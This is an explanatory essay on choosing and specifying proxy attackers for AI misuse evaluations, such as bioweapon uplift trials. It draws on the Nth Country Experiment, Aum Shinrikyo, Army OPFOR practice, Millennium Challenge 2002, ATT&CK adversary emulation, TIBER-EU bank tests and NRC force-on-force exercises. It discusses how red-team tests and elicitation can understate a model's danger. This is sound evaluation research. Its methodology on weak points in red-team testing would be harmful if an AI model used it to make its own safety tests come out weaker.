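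Those who favor testing experts argue that a dangerous model will help experts before it helps novices. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer, and may lack only one piece of knowledge or technique. By the time a novice can complete an entire project with a model's help, people with partial training may have been getting useful help for some time. A developer that waits for novices to succeed could miss this earlier help.

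But experts who can already carry out an attack have little to gain from a chatbot, as the earlier comparison of novices, amateurs and experts showed. If the anthrax attacker was a senior specialist, the case shows that trained people can be dangerous, but not that a chatbot would have made this attacker more dangerous. The argument for testing skilled people is stronger for those who are competent but stuck.

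What a developer needs to compare is how many additional successful attacks the model would cause in each group:

added successes = number of attackers × (success with the model − success without it)

Suppose a model raised the chance of a successful attack from zero to 0.1% for each of 300 novices. That would add 0.3 expected successes, the same number as raising the chance from 10% to 20% for each of three trained people. On these figures, neither group deserves priority on grounds of risk, unless one would do more damage per attack.

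The trained people's improvement is much easier to detect than the novices', though. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 200 people in each group. Detecting the novices' improvement would take roughly 8,000 in each. If 150 novices tried the task with the model, there would be an 86% chance that all of them failed.

This gives even developers that worry mainly about novices a good reason to test people with some training early on. Recruiting enough of them may be difficult, and their skills vary widely. Evaluators can reduce the effect of this variation by comparing each person's results on two similar tasks, one done with the model and one without, and varying the order.

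A model that gives trained people little help might still help novices by explaining basics that trained people already know. Which group to test first therefore depends on the decision. Partly trained proxies are better for an early warning, but a claim that the model is safe to offer to novices needs evidence about novices.

### Why the average participant can mislead

A success rate that looks negligible for one person may be alarming for a large group. If N attackers each try once, and each independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

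1 − (1 − p)^N

If 200 attackers each have an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each had a 0.1% chance without the model, it would be 18%. The model would then have more than tripled the chance of at least one successful attack while adding only 0.4 percentage points per attacker, far too little for a trial of 150 people to detect.

A long run of failures would not be reassuring either. As the previous section showed, after 299 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just below 1%. If 200 attackers each had a 1% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded.

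These figures assume that attackers succeed or fail independently. In practice, many attackers might follow the same faulty advice from a chatbot, or need a material that no supplier will sell them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chatbot's method works. If it works, each attacker has a 5% chance of success, and if it doesn't, nobody succeeds. The average chance per attacker is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success among 200 falls from 63% to 10%.

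The expected number of successful attacks is still one, because about ten attackers would succeed in the bad case. Correlated failure therefore makes harm less likely but more extensive if it occurs. The 10% figure would encourage a developer that cares only about preventing the first attack, but it should not encourage one that cares about total deaths unless the authorities could stop the later attackers after the first success.

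Differences in skill can have the opposite effect. Suppose 198 of the 200 attackers have no chance and two have a 50% chance each. The average chance is again 0.5% and the typical attacker is harmless, but there is a 75% chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

A small trial could miss people like these. If one volunteer in 100 has that level of ability, a trial of 20 people has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a trial of 150 still has a 22% chance. Reporting only the average would also hide a participant who nearly finished. Evaluators should also report the best performances and look at what those participants had in common. If they shared previous laboratory work or unusual skill with chatbots, evaluators could recruit more people like them.

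The volunteers' average performance is most useful if attackers resemble random draws from the same population. But real attackers select themselves. Some may attempt an attack because they have enough skill to expect success, and others because they don't know enough to realize it will fail.

### Have skill and money predicted success?

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, began the Nth Country Experiment, which used a proxy adversary. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next seek the bomb. Over the course of the experiment, three young physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work stood in for that state. The laboratory asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information.

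By 1967 the handful of physicists had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. Most governments could assemble a much stronger team, so the physicists' success was good evidence that a state with competent scientists could get past the design stage.

It was poor evidence that such a state could soon have a weapon. The physicists built nothing and did not need to obtain nuclear material. When they wanted to know the result of an experiment, they described it in writing and experienced weapons scientists supplied the answer. A real program would have had to run the experiment, pay for it and perhaps hide it. Relatively few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1967, although many have had physicists at least as well qualified.

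By contrast, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is not known to have killed anyone with biological weapons, although its leader wanted mass casualties. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, assets that outsiders later estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with graduate training in science. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members, describes years of work on biological weapons and repeated attempts to use them.

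An evaluator who had judged Aum by its budget and its members' degrees would probably have overestimated its biological program. Its chemical program did produce a weapon, sarin, which killed about 20 people and injured thousands in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both programs had the same leader and the same murderous aim, so neither wealth nor motive alone can explain why only the chemical program killed people.

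Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programs but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Police pressure also disrupted the work. The Livermore physicists had neither problem. They could admit mistakes, and knowledgeable people answered their questions. Volunteers in a well-run laboratory trial work in conditions closer to the physicists', which may make them more successful than an equally skilled terrorist group.

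Other groups could succeed where Aum failed. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. Aum kept going after accidents and failures, so counting its efforts as a single attempt would understate its persistence, but treating each attempt as independent would overstate its chances, because the same people could repeat the same mistakes. A model that pointed out those mistakes might have helped Aum more than another million dollars, if members had been willing to report them to their leader.

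## What do armies require of an opposing force?

An opposing force, or OPFOR, is a military unit that plays the enemy in training. The U.S. Army set up a formal OPFOR program in 1976 and has had to decide whom these proxies should represent ever since. It began by copying one named enemy, later invented a composite one, and now uses both kinds. Because the Army uses OPFORs mainly to train soldiers, while an evaluator wants to measure a danger, some of the Army's choices suit AI evaluations better than others.

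### From the Soviet Union to a composite enemy

According to the U.S. Army field manual *Opposing Force Operations* (2004), a 1976 regulation described an opposing force made from U.S. units "to portray a unit of a potential adversary armed force". The regulation named only the Soviet Union as a potential adversary, and a 1978 revision added North Korea.

Soldiers who played Soviet forces could read a great deal about them. *FM 100-2 Series*, a guide from the military publisher The Lightning Press, describes three unclassified Army manuals on Soviet tactics, specialized warfare and equipment. The equipment manual it lists dates from July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

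By the late 1990s the U.S. Army could no longer name one or two likely enemies. Its Field Manual 100-61, published in 1998, described a "capabilities-based" opposing force (OPFOR) that combined features of armies around the world. This composite enemy belonged to a fictional country called the State, and trainers could assemble its forces from options ranging from a small army with outdated equipment to a rival of the United States. The manual called this enemy "representative, but not predictive, of actual threats", meaning that real forces had capabilities like these, but the Army was not forecasting whom it would fight or what that enemy would do.

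The 2004 manual, which replaced FM 100-61, says that if the Army picked a single threat to train against, that threat "would almost certainly not be the one it would actually fight". It also credits the older approach with helping to win the 1991 Gulf War, because units used techniques there that they had practiced against specific threats. This is the Army's own assessment, and we can't know how differently trained units would have done. Still, it suggests that a close copy of one enemy can be useful preparation for another, at least when the two have similar weapons and methods.

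The Army still wants a close copy of the real enemy when conflict is imminent or a unit is rehearsing a particular mission. FM 100-61 called for this kind of opposing force to portray the real force "with the greatest possible fidelity", using the best classified and unclassified information. Trainers could fill gaps in that information with the parts of the composite opposing force that best fitted what they knew. An evaluator who knows a terrorist group's budget but not its laboratory skills could do the same, as long as the report stated which parts of the proxy were guesses.

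### Two sets of manuals

The U.S. Army now describes composite and real enemies in separate publications. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, explains that the TC 7-100 training circulars describe a composite built from the best tactical practices of states and armed groups worldwide. The command wanted an OPFOR that could challenge every task a U.S. brigade might perform, and it had never found a real force that could. The ATP 7-100 manuals cover Russia, North Korea, China and Iran individually. They suit mission rehearsals, in which success depends on knowing a specific enemy, but a faithful copy of one of these armies may leave some of the brigade's tasks untested.

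The regulation behind the program has also changed since 1976. A standards catalog lists the U.S. Army's *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (2015) as the latest version. Dunn (2021), in *Training Today's Army for Tomorrow's Threats*, expected the manuals on China and North Korea to appear that year and those on Russia and Iran in early 2022. The Army was also planning to update the 2004 field manual.

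Dunn calls the composite the most dangerous adversary the United States could face in a tactical fight. It may well be a bounding adversary for success rates, but combining everyone's best practices can produce an opponent far stronger than any real one. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of three groups is good at a different step. Each group has a 90% chance of completing its best step and a 30% chance of completing each of the others. If the steps are independent, each group succeeds about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). A composite with the best skill at every step succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), nine times as often.

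The composite is also a poor guide to uplift, as expert volunteers are. Suppose an AI model raises the chance of completing any weak step to 60%. Each real group's chance of success would quadruple, to about 32%, but the composite's chance would not change because it has no weak steps.

### An opponent who tries to win

An opposing force (OPFOR) must do more than copy the enemy's tanks and formations. FM 100-61, a U.S. Army field manual, asked for an "uncooperative sparring partner" and a flexible, thinking opponent that did not follow rigid templates. According to a 2018 U.S. Army statement, the OPFOR has to "both represent a plausible threat and challenge training tasks". These aims can conflict, because a plausible enemy may be bad at some of the things a unit needs to practice against.

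The Army gives people outside the opposing force (OPFOR) a say in how it portrays the enemy. Under FM 100-61, trainers had to submit their scenario to an "OPFOR-validating authority" before the OPFOR could start fighting. The 2004 manual makes the Training and Doctrine Command's intelligence chief responsible for approving the OPFOR program across the Army. A developer that chooses its own red team and then judges the team's realism itself has no such check.

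Freedom and fidelity can also conflict. An American officer playing a Soviet commander will tend to fight like an American if free to do whatever seems sensible. If the officer has to follow Soviet doctrine exactly, the other side may learn to exploit the doctrine's weaknesses, which is useful only if real Soviet commanders would have followed it just as strictly.

### What soldiers learned from losing

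In *Battlefield Realism*, a study for the Army, Warnick and Smith (1981) set out to learn whether American soldiers, especially tank crews, had to do their jobs differently when they faced a realistic Soviet-style opponent.

Warnick and Smith drew on two exercises. In 1978, at Fort Irwin in California, about 19 platoons defended positions against an opposing force (OPFOR) with 31 vehicles modified to look Soviet, which attacked behind smoke and jammed the defenders' radios. Warnick and Smith interviewed some participants in 1980 and used the answers to write a questionnaire. They gave it to 124 people in a Marine Corps test of an antiarmor vehicle, 77 on the American side and 47 in the OPFOR. In that test, lasers simulated gunfire and a computer calculated who had been hit.

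Of the 77 on the American side, 46 said they had found no part of their job that needed to change, and 24 said they had. Interviews showed that most of the changes involved doing familiar tasks faster and with fewer mistakes. The Marines' officers had considered them well trained, but the OPFOR frequently beat them, and units needed at least four or five rounds before they were composed enough to handle its assault. Seventy of the 77 thought regular practice against an OPFOR would improve their skills.

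These are mostly opinions, and the study had no comparison group that trained for the same time without an OPFOR. The Marines' defeats also don't show that the Soviet army would have beaten them. Warnick and Smith looked for exercises realistic enough that they could expect the OPFOR to win at first, so early American losses were nearly a condition for inclusion.

Some of the Marines' improvement may also have come from familiarity with the test. They fought repeatedly over the same ground, and Warnick and Smith point out that the Marines could learn which landmarks an enemy vehicle had to pass before it came within range. A developer that keeps improving its safeguards against the same red team could be misled in the same way, because the red team would succeed less often over time, but a new attacker might still do as well as the red team did at first.

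Many participants on both sides did not believe the enemy they had faced was realistic. They doubted that Soviet troops would charge across open ground under fire, or keep following a dead leader's last order after it had stopped making sense. Warnick and Smith replied that the portrayal reflected the best available intelligence, and cited German accounts of fighting the Soviets in the Second World War. Those accounts were decades old and came from the side that lost, so the participants had some reason for doubt. But they had little to judge by except what they would have done themselves. In another test from the same period, the organizers had great difficulty getting an American unit to stick to Soviet tactics.

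Volunteers in a biology trial may also struggle to imitate a less competent attacker. A careful graduate student playing a reckless amateur will probably keep careful habits, such as labeling tubes.

OPFOR crews also grew bored of repeating the same attacks for weeks, and their morale suffered. Some officers suggested alternating two OPFOR units. Evaluators who rely on a small group of contractors for every new model might consider alternating red teams too, because a bored team's failure is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

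Warnick and Smith were more worried about the commanders. Earlier research by Smith had found that officers resisted realistic opponents because they feared defeat would damage their careers. He and Warnick warned the Army's planned National Training Center to expect pressure to "water down" the opposing force. A company that cannot release its model until a red team fails has much the same reason to want a weak red team.

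### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the U.S. Joint Forces Command tested new ideas about fast, information-driven warfare in an exercise set in 2007. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, in a mix of live events and computer simulation. The exercise cost $250 million. The U.S. side was called Blue, and the enemy was called Red.

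Beforehand, General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters that the exercise was "free play" and that "the OPFOR has the ability to win here" (quoted in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Recommended reading*, 2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red's forces.

Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack, so he attacked first. Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat the simulated U.S. battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

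The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper disputed this in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report partly declassified by the Pentagon in 2024. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had judged the losses to be much heavier. A flaw in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when the officer removed every hit by those missiles, only the cruiser *Antietam* was spared. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had based their figure on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

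His report lists the restrictions on Red one by one, usually with the controllers' reasons, and rates how much each would affect an assessment of the new ideas. These were some of the main ones:

| Restriction on Red | Controllers' reason | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
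| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed before play began | Blue could not adjust its orders during that period | Moderate |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would have been too highly classified | Significant |
| Controllers direct Red's forces from July 29 | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |

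Van Riper believed that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after July 29. Controllers had Red switch on the radars of some of its air-defense systems so that Blue could strike them. A week later, they told Red to script a surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to take all four.

Van Riper's Red forces avoided radio, using couriers for sensitive messages and flashing lights to direct aircraft. The controllers' staff initially assumed that if Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to cell phones and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They changed their minds only after detailed briefings. A proxy who is free to choose a strategy is useful partly because they may choose one that the test's designers did not think of.

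The exercise also had defenders. The command's final report called Millennium Challenge "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) quoted General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying, "The money was well spent." A later blog analysis, *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), argues that tests of equipment and concepts often need scripting and that such a large and complex exercise could not have been free play.

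Refloating Blue's fleet was reasonable. If it had stayed sunk, thousands of people would have had little to do for the rest of the exercise, and the command would have learned nothing about the later stages of its plan. But Blue's eventual victory shouldn't be counted as evidence that the plan worked. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to deliver a Blue win.

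Red's early success also calls for some caution, because it happened once, in an imperfect simulation. Red was banned from attacking Blue's deployment, so Blue's ships had already reached the Gulf unharmed when play began. Van Riper complained about this restriction, but it may have given him more targets.

Van Riper gave three possible explanations for Blue's trouble with the islands: Blue's planning system failed, the simulation left Red with too many troops, or the designers made Red too strong from the start. The exercise was meant to test Blue's plan, but its results could not show whether the plan was bad or the enemy was unrealistically strong.

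Evaluators could copy the format of Van Riper's report. For a biology trial, they might list restrictions such as fixed working hours, a ban on buying certain materials or a rule against asking outside experts, and estimate how much each one changes the result. They should also settle disputes about the attacker's character in advance. Van Riper objected that the description he was using of Red's commander clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons, but the exercise was already under way and the controllers had the final say.

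### Training against an enemy and measuring one

The Army still openly constrains its OPFOR. Under the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), controllers of division-level exercises can decide the results of simulated artillery engagements in advance to meet training objectives. They also limit the artillery the OPFOR may use against live units, and restore both sides to full strength at the start of each phase. These rules make sense for training, because a unit that loses all its tanks on the first day would waste the rest of its visit. But they also mean that a unit's record at the center is not an estimate of how it would do against Russia.

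For training, it may not matter much if the OPFOR is stronger than any real enemy. Soldiers who learn to react quickly enough for an exceptionally fast opponent will also be quick enough for a slower one, although they may pick up habits that work only against their training opponent.

An AI evaluator can likewise be reassured if an unrealistically strong proxy fails, but if the proxy succeeds, the evaluator needs to know how much weaker real attackers are. Suppose a red team gets a workable attack plan out of a model in 30% of its attempts. The model is alarming if real attackers would do equally well, but if they would succeed in only 0.3% of attempts, the developer might reasonably choose different safeguards.

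An evaluator could vary the proxy's strength to find out how much it affects the results. Commanders in the Marine Corps test recommended that training start with a simple opposing force and add speed, smoke, electronic warfare and artillery in stages, so that units could get used to each. An evaluator could similarly give comparable groups of volunteers progressively more time, money or expert advice and record how much each addition raises their success rate. The evaluator would still have to decide which group most resembles the real attacker. Nuclear security exercises address this by specifying the attacker's strength in writing before the test.

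## How do security testers specify and imitate an attacker?

Computer security testers often imitate a particular group of hackers step by step, using records of its past break-ins. The U.S. nuclear regulator has few attacks on power plants to copy, so it describes the kind of attackers a plant must be able to stop, and a mock force plays them. Both methods define the attacker before the test starts, but imitating a known group requires much more evidence.

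### From incident report to imitation

Adversary emulation is security testing that copies the known methods of a particular attacker. Much of it relies on ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' behavior maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. When a security company publishes a report on a break-in, MITRE's analysts sort what the hackers did into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the hackers' goal at some stage of the attack, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. If the hackers emailed an employee a link to a malicious website, the analysts would file this as a spearphishing link, under the tactic of initial access. They also record which group did it, and so build up a profile of each group.

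Testers can turn such a profile into a plan and then a test. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* describes how this MITRE offshoot runs its evaluations. The testers choose a threat, write an emulation plan, carry it out and release the results. They perform the techniques in a logical order, as an attacker would, instead of trying each one separately. They also vary how they perform a technique, because two groups may use the same one very differently.

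MITRE's *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2018) describes how to imitate APT3, a hacking group that security researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The plan has three phases. Testers first set up servers to control their malicious software and get it running on one of the target's computers. They then explore the network, obtain passwords and extra privileges, and move to other machines. Finally, they collect documents and send them out of the network. MITRE drew on public reports about APT3 and filled the gaps with best estimates based on experience. Baker and Carver (2020), in *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library*, caution that such plans don't represent the real group exactly.

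A company that runs this test learns at which step, if any, its security staff would notice APT3. Testers who broke in using their own favorite method could show that the network was vulnerable, but not whether the company would catch APT3.

The main weakness of adversary emulation is that it copies observed behavior, so it misses new methods and attackers whom nobody has caught. It also gives too much weight to methods that are easy to detect. Suppose hackers break into 100 companies with a noisy method that defenders notice 60% of the time, and another 100 with a quiet method that defenders notice 5% of the time. The incident reports would describe 60 noisy break-ins and 5 quiet ones. Testers who relied on these reports would think the noisy method was 12 times as common, and would mostly check defenses against attacks that defenders already tend to catch.

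The records are also incomplete. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) found that only 35.6% of the techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks appear in at least one recorded campaign (a particular series of intrusions). The paper also looked for sequences of techniques that recur across campaigns and found no reusable pattern. Testers may therefore know that a group has used 20 techniques, but not in what order or how one led to the next, and will have to make up the rest of the attack themselves.

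### Testing banks with fresh intelligence

European financial regulators rely less on old reports, because each of their tests starts with new research on who might attack the particular bank. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how testers can attack the live systems of banks and other financial companies in a controlled way. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes similar tests compulsory for many of the most important institutions. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, according to the ECB's guide for banks (2025). The detailed testing rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

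An outside threat intelligence firm writes the description of the attackers. It typically spends about four weeks studying who might target the bank, how they work and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords. It then proposes several scenarios, each with a different attacker. A small control team, made up mainly of bank employees who know about the test, chooses at least three of these scenarios.

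A separate team of testers carries out the attacks. The bank may use its own employees, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The same company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but it must keep the two groups apart. The financial authority approves the intelligence report and the attack plan, and can stop the bank from hiring a firm that does not meet the requirements.

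The bank's security staff don't know about the test, because they would probably be more alert than usual if they did. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach "flags", which are targets inside the bank's most important systems, and they can improvise if their first approach fails. They have more freedom than a team that follows the APT3 plan exactly, but the scenario still determines which attacker they imitate and what that attacker wants.

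The ECB recognizes that 12 weeks may not be enough. Real attackers may have months to prepare, and they can break laws that testers have to obey. The bank can therefore give the testers information about its systems in advance, provided that an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have obtained it. If the testers still get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. The authority's test managers must agree to any leg-up. The ECB rules out leg-ups that switch off security controls or hand over the flags.

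Leg-ups make the test more useful to the bank but change what a success means. Suppose real attackers have a 10% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then reaching the payment system and a 60% chance of then making a fraudulent transfer. Their chance of completing the attack is 3%. Equally capable testers who start inside the network have a 30% chance. Anyone who overlooked the leg-up would overestimate the real attackers' chance tenfold. The testers' final report has to list every leg-up they received, which helps readers avoid this mistake.

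At most one of the selected scenarios may depart from the intelligence. The ECB calls it "scenario-X", and the intelligence firm can use it to test methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. This partly makes up for the reliance on past attacks, but it is limited to methods the firm's experts can think of.

### An attacker defined by regulation

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has specified an attacker for nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Every plant must be able to defend itself against this attacker, called the design basis threat. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section on protecting nuclear plants and materials, describes well-trained attackers willing to kill or die. They may have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, vehicles and help from someone inside the plant. Plants must also prepare for vehicle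 bombs on land and water, and for cyberattacks. The NRC keeps more sensitive details secret.

When the NRC revised its description of the threat in 2003, it had no intelligence about specific plans to attack a plant, so its staff looked at terrorism elsewhere. They based the maximum number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The NRC also assumed that if there were several cells, as on September 11, 2001, they would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

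The design basis threat is smaller than the largest attack that terrorists could carry out. NRC staff had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use two particular weapons against a plant, but the commissioners left both out because they thought a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against them. The commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. The staff had already dropped some other weapons after meetings with the industry, which considered certain weapons too expensive to defend against. NRC officials attributed these changes to further analysis, but GAO thought the process gave the appearance of industry influence.

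The NRC combined in one document its judgments of what terrorists could do and what a power company should have to stop. A regulator can legitimately limit a company's legal duty, but a plant that defeats the mock attackers has shown only that it can meet that duty, and a stronger group might still get through. If an AI developer wrote the two judgments down separately, readers could more easily see which dangers it had decided to leave to others.

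The NRC tests the plants with force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks on a working power station. Inspectors first visit the plant, use tabletop drills to look for weaknesses, and choose the equipment that the attackers will try to destroy. The mock force plans its attack, and the inspectors review the plan. During the inspectors' second visit, the mock force attacks several times, with lasers simulating gunfire, while a separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant. Observers follow the attackers, controllers settle who won each encounter, and the inspectors decide the result of the exercise.

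### Guards who tested guards

Before 2001, each nuclear plant supplied its own mock attackers, often guards from that plant or others. Pilot exercises after the September 11 attacks showed that these teams did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would. The NRC therefore decided to set standards for a permanent mock force, which the industry would recruit and train.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), industry representatives had resisted a single force because they worried it would become skilled enough over time to exceed the design basis threat. That objection is fair from a company that has to meet a fixed standard, but an AI evaluator who wanted an upper bound on the danger would welcome such a force.

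In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the Wackenhut Corporation to run the mock attack force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. POGO, a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman. One fear was that the mock attackers would deliberately lose at plants that Wackenhut guarded. An NRC official also wondered whether they would attack more aggressively at plants guarded by its competitors.

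The NRC replied that it had directed its staff to ensure a "clear separation of functions" within Wackenhut. The institute promised that the mock force's manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard division, that the force would recruit from all plants, including those that competitors guarded, and that no member would attack their home plant.

The NRC's inspector general considered these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee complete separation. The steps were also voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The institute could check the rosters, but it had to rely on the chief executive's word that the manager was independent. In March 2006 that manager moved to another job at Wackenhut.

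The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the scenarios. But in another set of exercises, GAO observed a lapse that might have given guards useful information about the planned attack. Neither review shows that Wackenhut's mock attackers ever lost on purpose. The NRC's best protection against this was probably that its own inspectors chose the targets and watched the attacks, because a team would have had to hold back in front of them.

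According to a later NRC description of the program, military advisors from U.S. Special Operations Command independently evaluate the mock adversary force's performance. An AI developer could similarly ask outside specialists to grade its red team.

In April 2026 the commissioners voted to change the arrangement again and phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The plants will then run the exercises themselves, while the NRC observes and continues to choose the target. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said the change would add realism because the plants know their facilities better than the NRC. The NRC will also stop labeling the outcome "effective" or "ineffective" so that both sides concentrate on learning.

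Groom has a point about realism, since the design basis threat includes help from a knowledgeable insider. But a plant that helps to plan the attack has an interest in choosing one it can stop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* criticizes the wider changes as a return to the level of oversight before the 2001 attacks. NRC staff reported that inspectors kept finding deficiencies at plants despite multiple earlier exercises. Without outcome labels, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether plants are getting better at stopping an attack.

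### Attackers who target the AI developer

Researchers have also written something like a design basis threat for AI developers to use in protecting their own computers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity" for attackers who might try to steal a model's weights. Each level describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it.

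| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | 1 year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

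The levels also differ in what attackers start with. For example, an amateur has no hacking infrastructure, whereas a state agency has legal protection and can use intercepted communications.

The EU's code of practice for AI developers defines an attacker almost the same as RAND's OC3, except that the code treats insiders separately. Developers who sign it must set a security goal that covers, among others, "non-state external threats", which it defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

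These definitions describe attacks on the developer, not misuse of its model. The ten professionals are trying to break in and steal the weights or something equally valuable, whereas a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus may need only an ordinary account. Expert hackers may know no biology, and a brilliant virologist who knows nothing about hacking would rank at the bottom of RAND's scale. A developer that can keep out ten professional hackers has therefore not shown that its chatbot is safe to offer to professional biologists. The two dangers are connected mainly because someone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

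The definitions make it easier to see how far a security test falls short of the attacker. For a bank test, the EU requires an outside team of at least three people who attack for at least 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks. If "several months" means four, the code's ten professionals would put in about 170 person-weeks. A minimal bank-style test of an AI developer would therefore use about a fifth of the attacker's labor, and the testers would probably need inside information and leg-ups to make up the difference. No developer could stage the thousand-person, multi-year operation that OC5 describes, so developers can use OC5 to design their defenses but not to run a full-scale test.

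### What AI evaluators could borrow

An evaluator could describe the terrorist in the virus example the way RAND describes a hacker: one person with a biology degree, a year of evenings and weekends, $20,000, a rented room, an ordinary chatbot subscription and no expert friends. These details are invented, and a real evaluator would have to defend each one. Readers could then compare the description with the trial and see, for instance, that the volunteers had eight weeks and a proper laboratory. They could not make this comparison if the evaluator had written only "low-resource actor".

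Leg-ups would help in laboratory trials where most people fail at an early step. If 90% of the volunteers can't keep their cells alive, the organizers learn little about how the chatbot would help with the later steps. They could give these volunteers a healthy culture, record that they did so, and let them continue. However, people who needed help with the cells may be less skilled than an attacker who could get through that step alone, so their later failures might make the danger look smaller than it is.

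AI evaluators could also divide the work as bank tests do. A government institute with access to classified intelligence would be better placed than the developer to write the threat description, and it has less to gain from describing a weak attacker. The developer knows its model best, so it would still need to contribute, just as banks contribute knowledge of their own systems.

ATT&CK has no good equivalent for biological weapons. MITRE can describe a hacking group's habits because hackers attack often and defenders publish reports about them. Evaluators who tried to build a similar catalog of biological attackers would have only a handful of dissimilar cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters. They would also have trouble publishing the details, since a step-by-step account of how somebody made a weapon could help others make one.

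The NRC's method suits rare attacks better. Evaluators could likewise estimate an attacker's money, group size and patience from other kinds of terrorism, but not their laboratory skill, because a record of bombings contains almost no information about how well bombers would grow viruses. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than in banking. If a bank's threat report overlooks a method, hackers will probably soon use it on some bank, and the next report can include it. An evaluator who underestimates biological attackers may not find out until one of them succeeds.

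Even a complete record of past attacks would mostly describe people who worked without a capable AI model. They chose their methods partly by ruling out those they found too difficult. A group that gave up on bacteria and turned to explosives might have kept working on bacteria if a chatbot could have explained why its cultures kept dying.

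## How far does a weaker model, or a poorly used one, understate the danger?

Evaluators can describe a terrorist's money, skills and patience accurately and still underestimate the danger. They may get less out of the AI model than an attacker would, or rely on results from an older model. If they use a second model to play the attacker, it may attack poorly. Researchers have measured all three errors, and some are large.

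### The right model, used badly

By 2023 it was clear that people could greatly improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it better, or having it write several answers and choosing the best. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, the paper estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. When a technique required further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper reports no new experiments, and the models it covers are now old. But it showed that improving a leading model might be well within the budget of someone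 who could never afford to build one.

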